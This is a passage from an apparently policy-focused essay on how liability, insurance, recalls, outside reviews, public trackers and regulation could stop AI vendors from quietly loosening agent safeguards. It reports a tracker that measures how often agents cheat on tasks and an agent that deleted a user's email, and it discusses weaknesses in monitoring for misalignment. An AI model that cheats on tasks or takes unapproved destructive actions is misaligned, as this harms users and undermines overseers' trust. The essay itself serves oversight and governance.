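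In the earlier worked example, a vendor that bore less than 41% of the losses had no reason to keep a confirmation, so bearing a third would not be enough. With the punitive damages, Tesla owed nearly 1.9 times the full compensation, which would be more than enough if every victim recovered on those terms. If only one in five did, a vendor would bear about 38% of the losses on average and would still gain by dropping the confirmation.

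Regulators can recall some products before victims sue. The AI Office will be able to recall high-risk systems under its authority. In the United States, the road safety regulator can recall cars and the FDA can recall medical devices, but neither can recall a general coding agent. Recalling an agent would be technically easy, since a vendor can restore an old default overnight.

Insurers can impose conditions without waiting for a legislature. In 2022 Travelers, an American insurer, sued to cancel a cyber policy because the customer had said it used multi-factor authentication, an extra check at login, when it mostly did not. The customer agreed to give up the policy. An insurer could likewise ask whether a company's agents need approval before they act on live systems, and refuse to pay claims if the answer was no longer true. This would bind the organisation that deploys the agent more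 than the vendor, but large customers could pass the requirement on to vendors.

The market for this kind of cover is still young. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. An exclusion helps preserve a limit only by leaving the customer with more of the risk. Some specialist cover is more promising. In 2025 underwriters at Lloyd's of London began to offer a policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, that can pay out when an AI system performs worse than it did at the start. This gives the insurer a reason to keep measuring the system against its original baseline.

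### Would an outside reviewer notice?

All these remedies depend on somebody noticing that a limit has changed. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, had unusually good access for its review of Anthropic's risk reporting. *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, from October 2026, assesses the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It had much less faith in Anthropic's safeguards, and it was not confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed.

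METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. Those examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which is a strong argument for giving reviewers private access. But METR was studying catastrophic misalignment at one point in time. A reviewer with that assignment would have no particular reason to notice that Claude Code had started to allow pushes to a project's main branch.

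Public trackers test models more often and cover several companies. In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a measure of how often agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. The rate ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Differences that large are easy to see, but a small change in a model that rarely cheats is harder to detect. By the formula used earlier for product experiments, reliably detecting an increase from 0.8% to 1.6% would take about 2,900 runs of each version. Because this kind of tracker measures the model's behavior, it could also miss a new default in the product around the model.

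Surveys of disclosure cover products, but infrequently. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information about 30 agents as of the end of 2025. It found no published internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Among the 13 most autonomous agents, developers had disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four. An annual survey can show which companies disclose little, but if a company loosened a limit in January, readers would not learn of it from the survey until the next edition.

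None of these three would reliably detect a loosened default between releases, even though defaults are the easiest kind of limit to check. A tester could open a new account on each product every week, leave the settings alone, and ask the agent to attempt the same 40 actions, such as deleting a shared file or paying for an order. If software used to require confirmation every time and no longer does, a single attempt will show it. Detecting that a model has become less likely to ask for confirmation takes more tests, nearly 900 of each version for a fall from 92% to 88%. Vendors also release changes to some users before others, so the tester would need several accounts in different countries and on different plans.

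Outside review would need somebody to pay for it who also has the authority to demand an explanation. In a statement of research priorities that more than 100 experts contributed to, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) observe that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. They also find that responsibility for agents is spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, so each can easily assume that another is checking.

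### Could rules make the safeguards worse?

A law that required a prompt before every action could keep prompts in place that protect nobody, because approval fatigue leads users to accept them without reading. EU rules on cookie consent similarly led websites to show banners that many people dismiss unread, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to reduce them. A vendor that had to keep a useless confirmation would also have less reason to develop a better check.

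The EU's new ban on certain image generators shows how a law can keep a safeguard in place without specifying its form. Since December 2, 2026, a company may not market a system that foreseeably produces sexual images of real people without their consent unless it has reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this. The European Parliament and Council list filters, refusal training and abuse detection as possible measures, and expect providers to keep up with the state of the art. A similar rule for agents could require effective protection against unauthorised payments and let the company choose between a confirmation step, a classifier and a spending cap. The regulator would then have to measure whether the protection worked, which is harder than checking whether a confirmation step exists.

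Oversight duties can also turn into paperwork. Mitchell and colleagues observe that governance frameworks list what an overseer should be able to do but give little attention to whether people can realistically do it, and that the burden currently falls almost entirely on users. For example, a company might try to meet the duty to keep people aware of automation bias by showing them a training slide. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe responsibility for this bias as divided asymmetrically between providers and the organisations that use their systems. Regulators could reduce the paperwork problem by asking for results, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, which is much better evidence than the number of employees who completed a course.

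Compliance costs favour large companies, because an assessment costs the same however many customers a company has. If one costs $200,000, a vendor with ten million users pays two cents per user, while a start-up with 10,000 users pays $20. Legislators have responded with exemptions. California's framework duties apply only above $500 million in revenue, and the 2026 amendments to the AI Act extended simpler quality-management rules to all small and medium-sized companies. But a small developer's agent can delete just as much of a user's email as a large developer's can, and the open-source agent that deleted Summer Yue's email did not come from a large laboratory. A few duties for every developer, such as publishing the default limits and dating each change to them, would cost a start-up very little and give outside testers a baseline.
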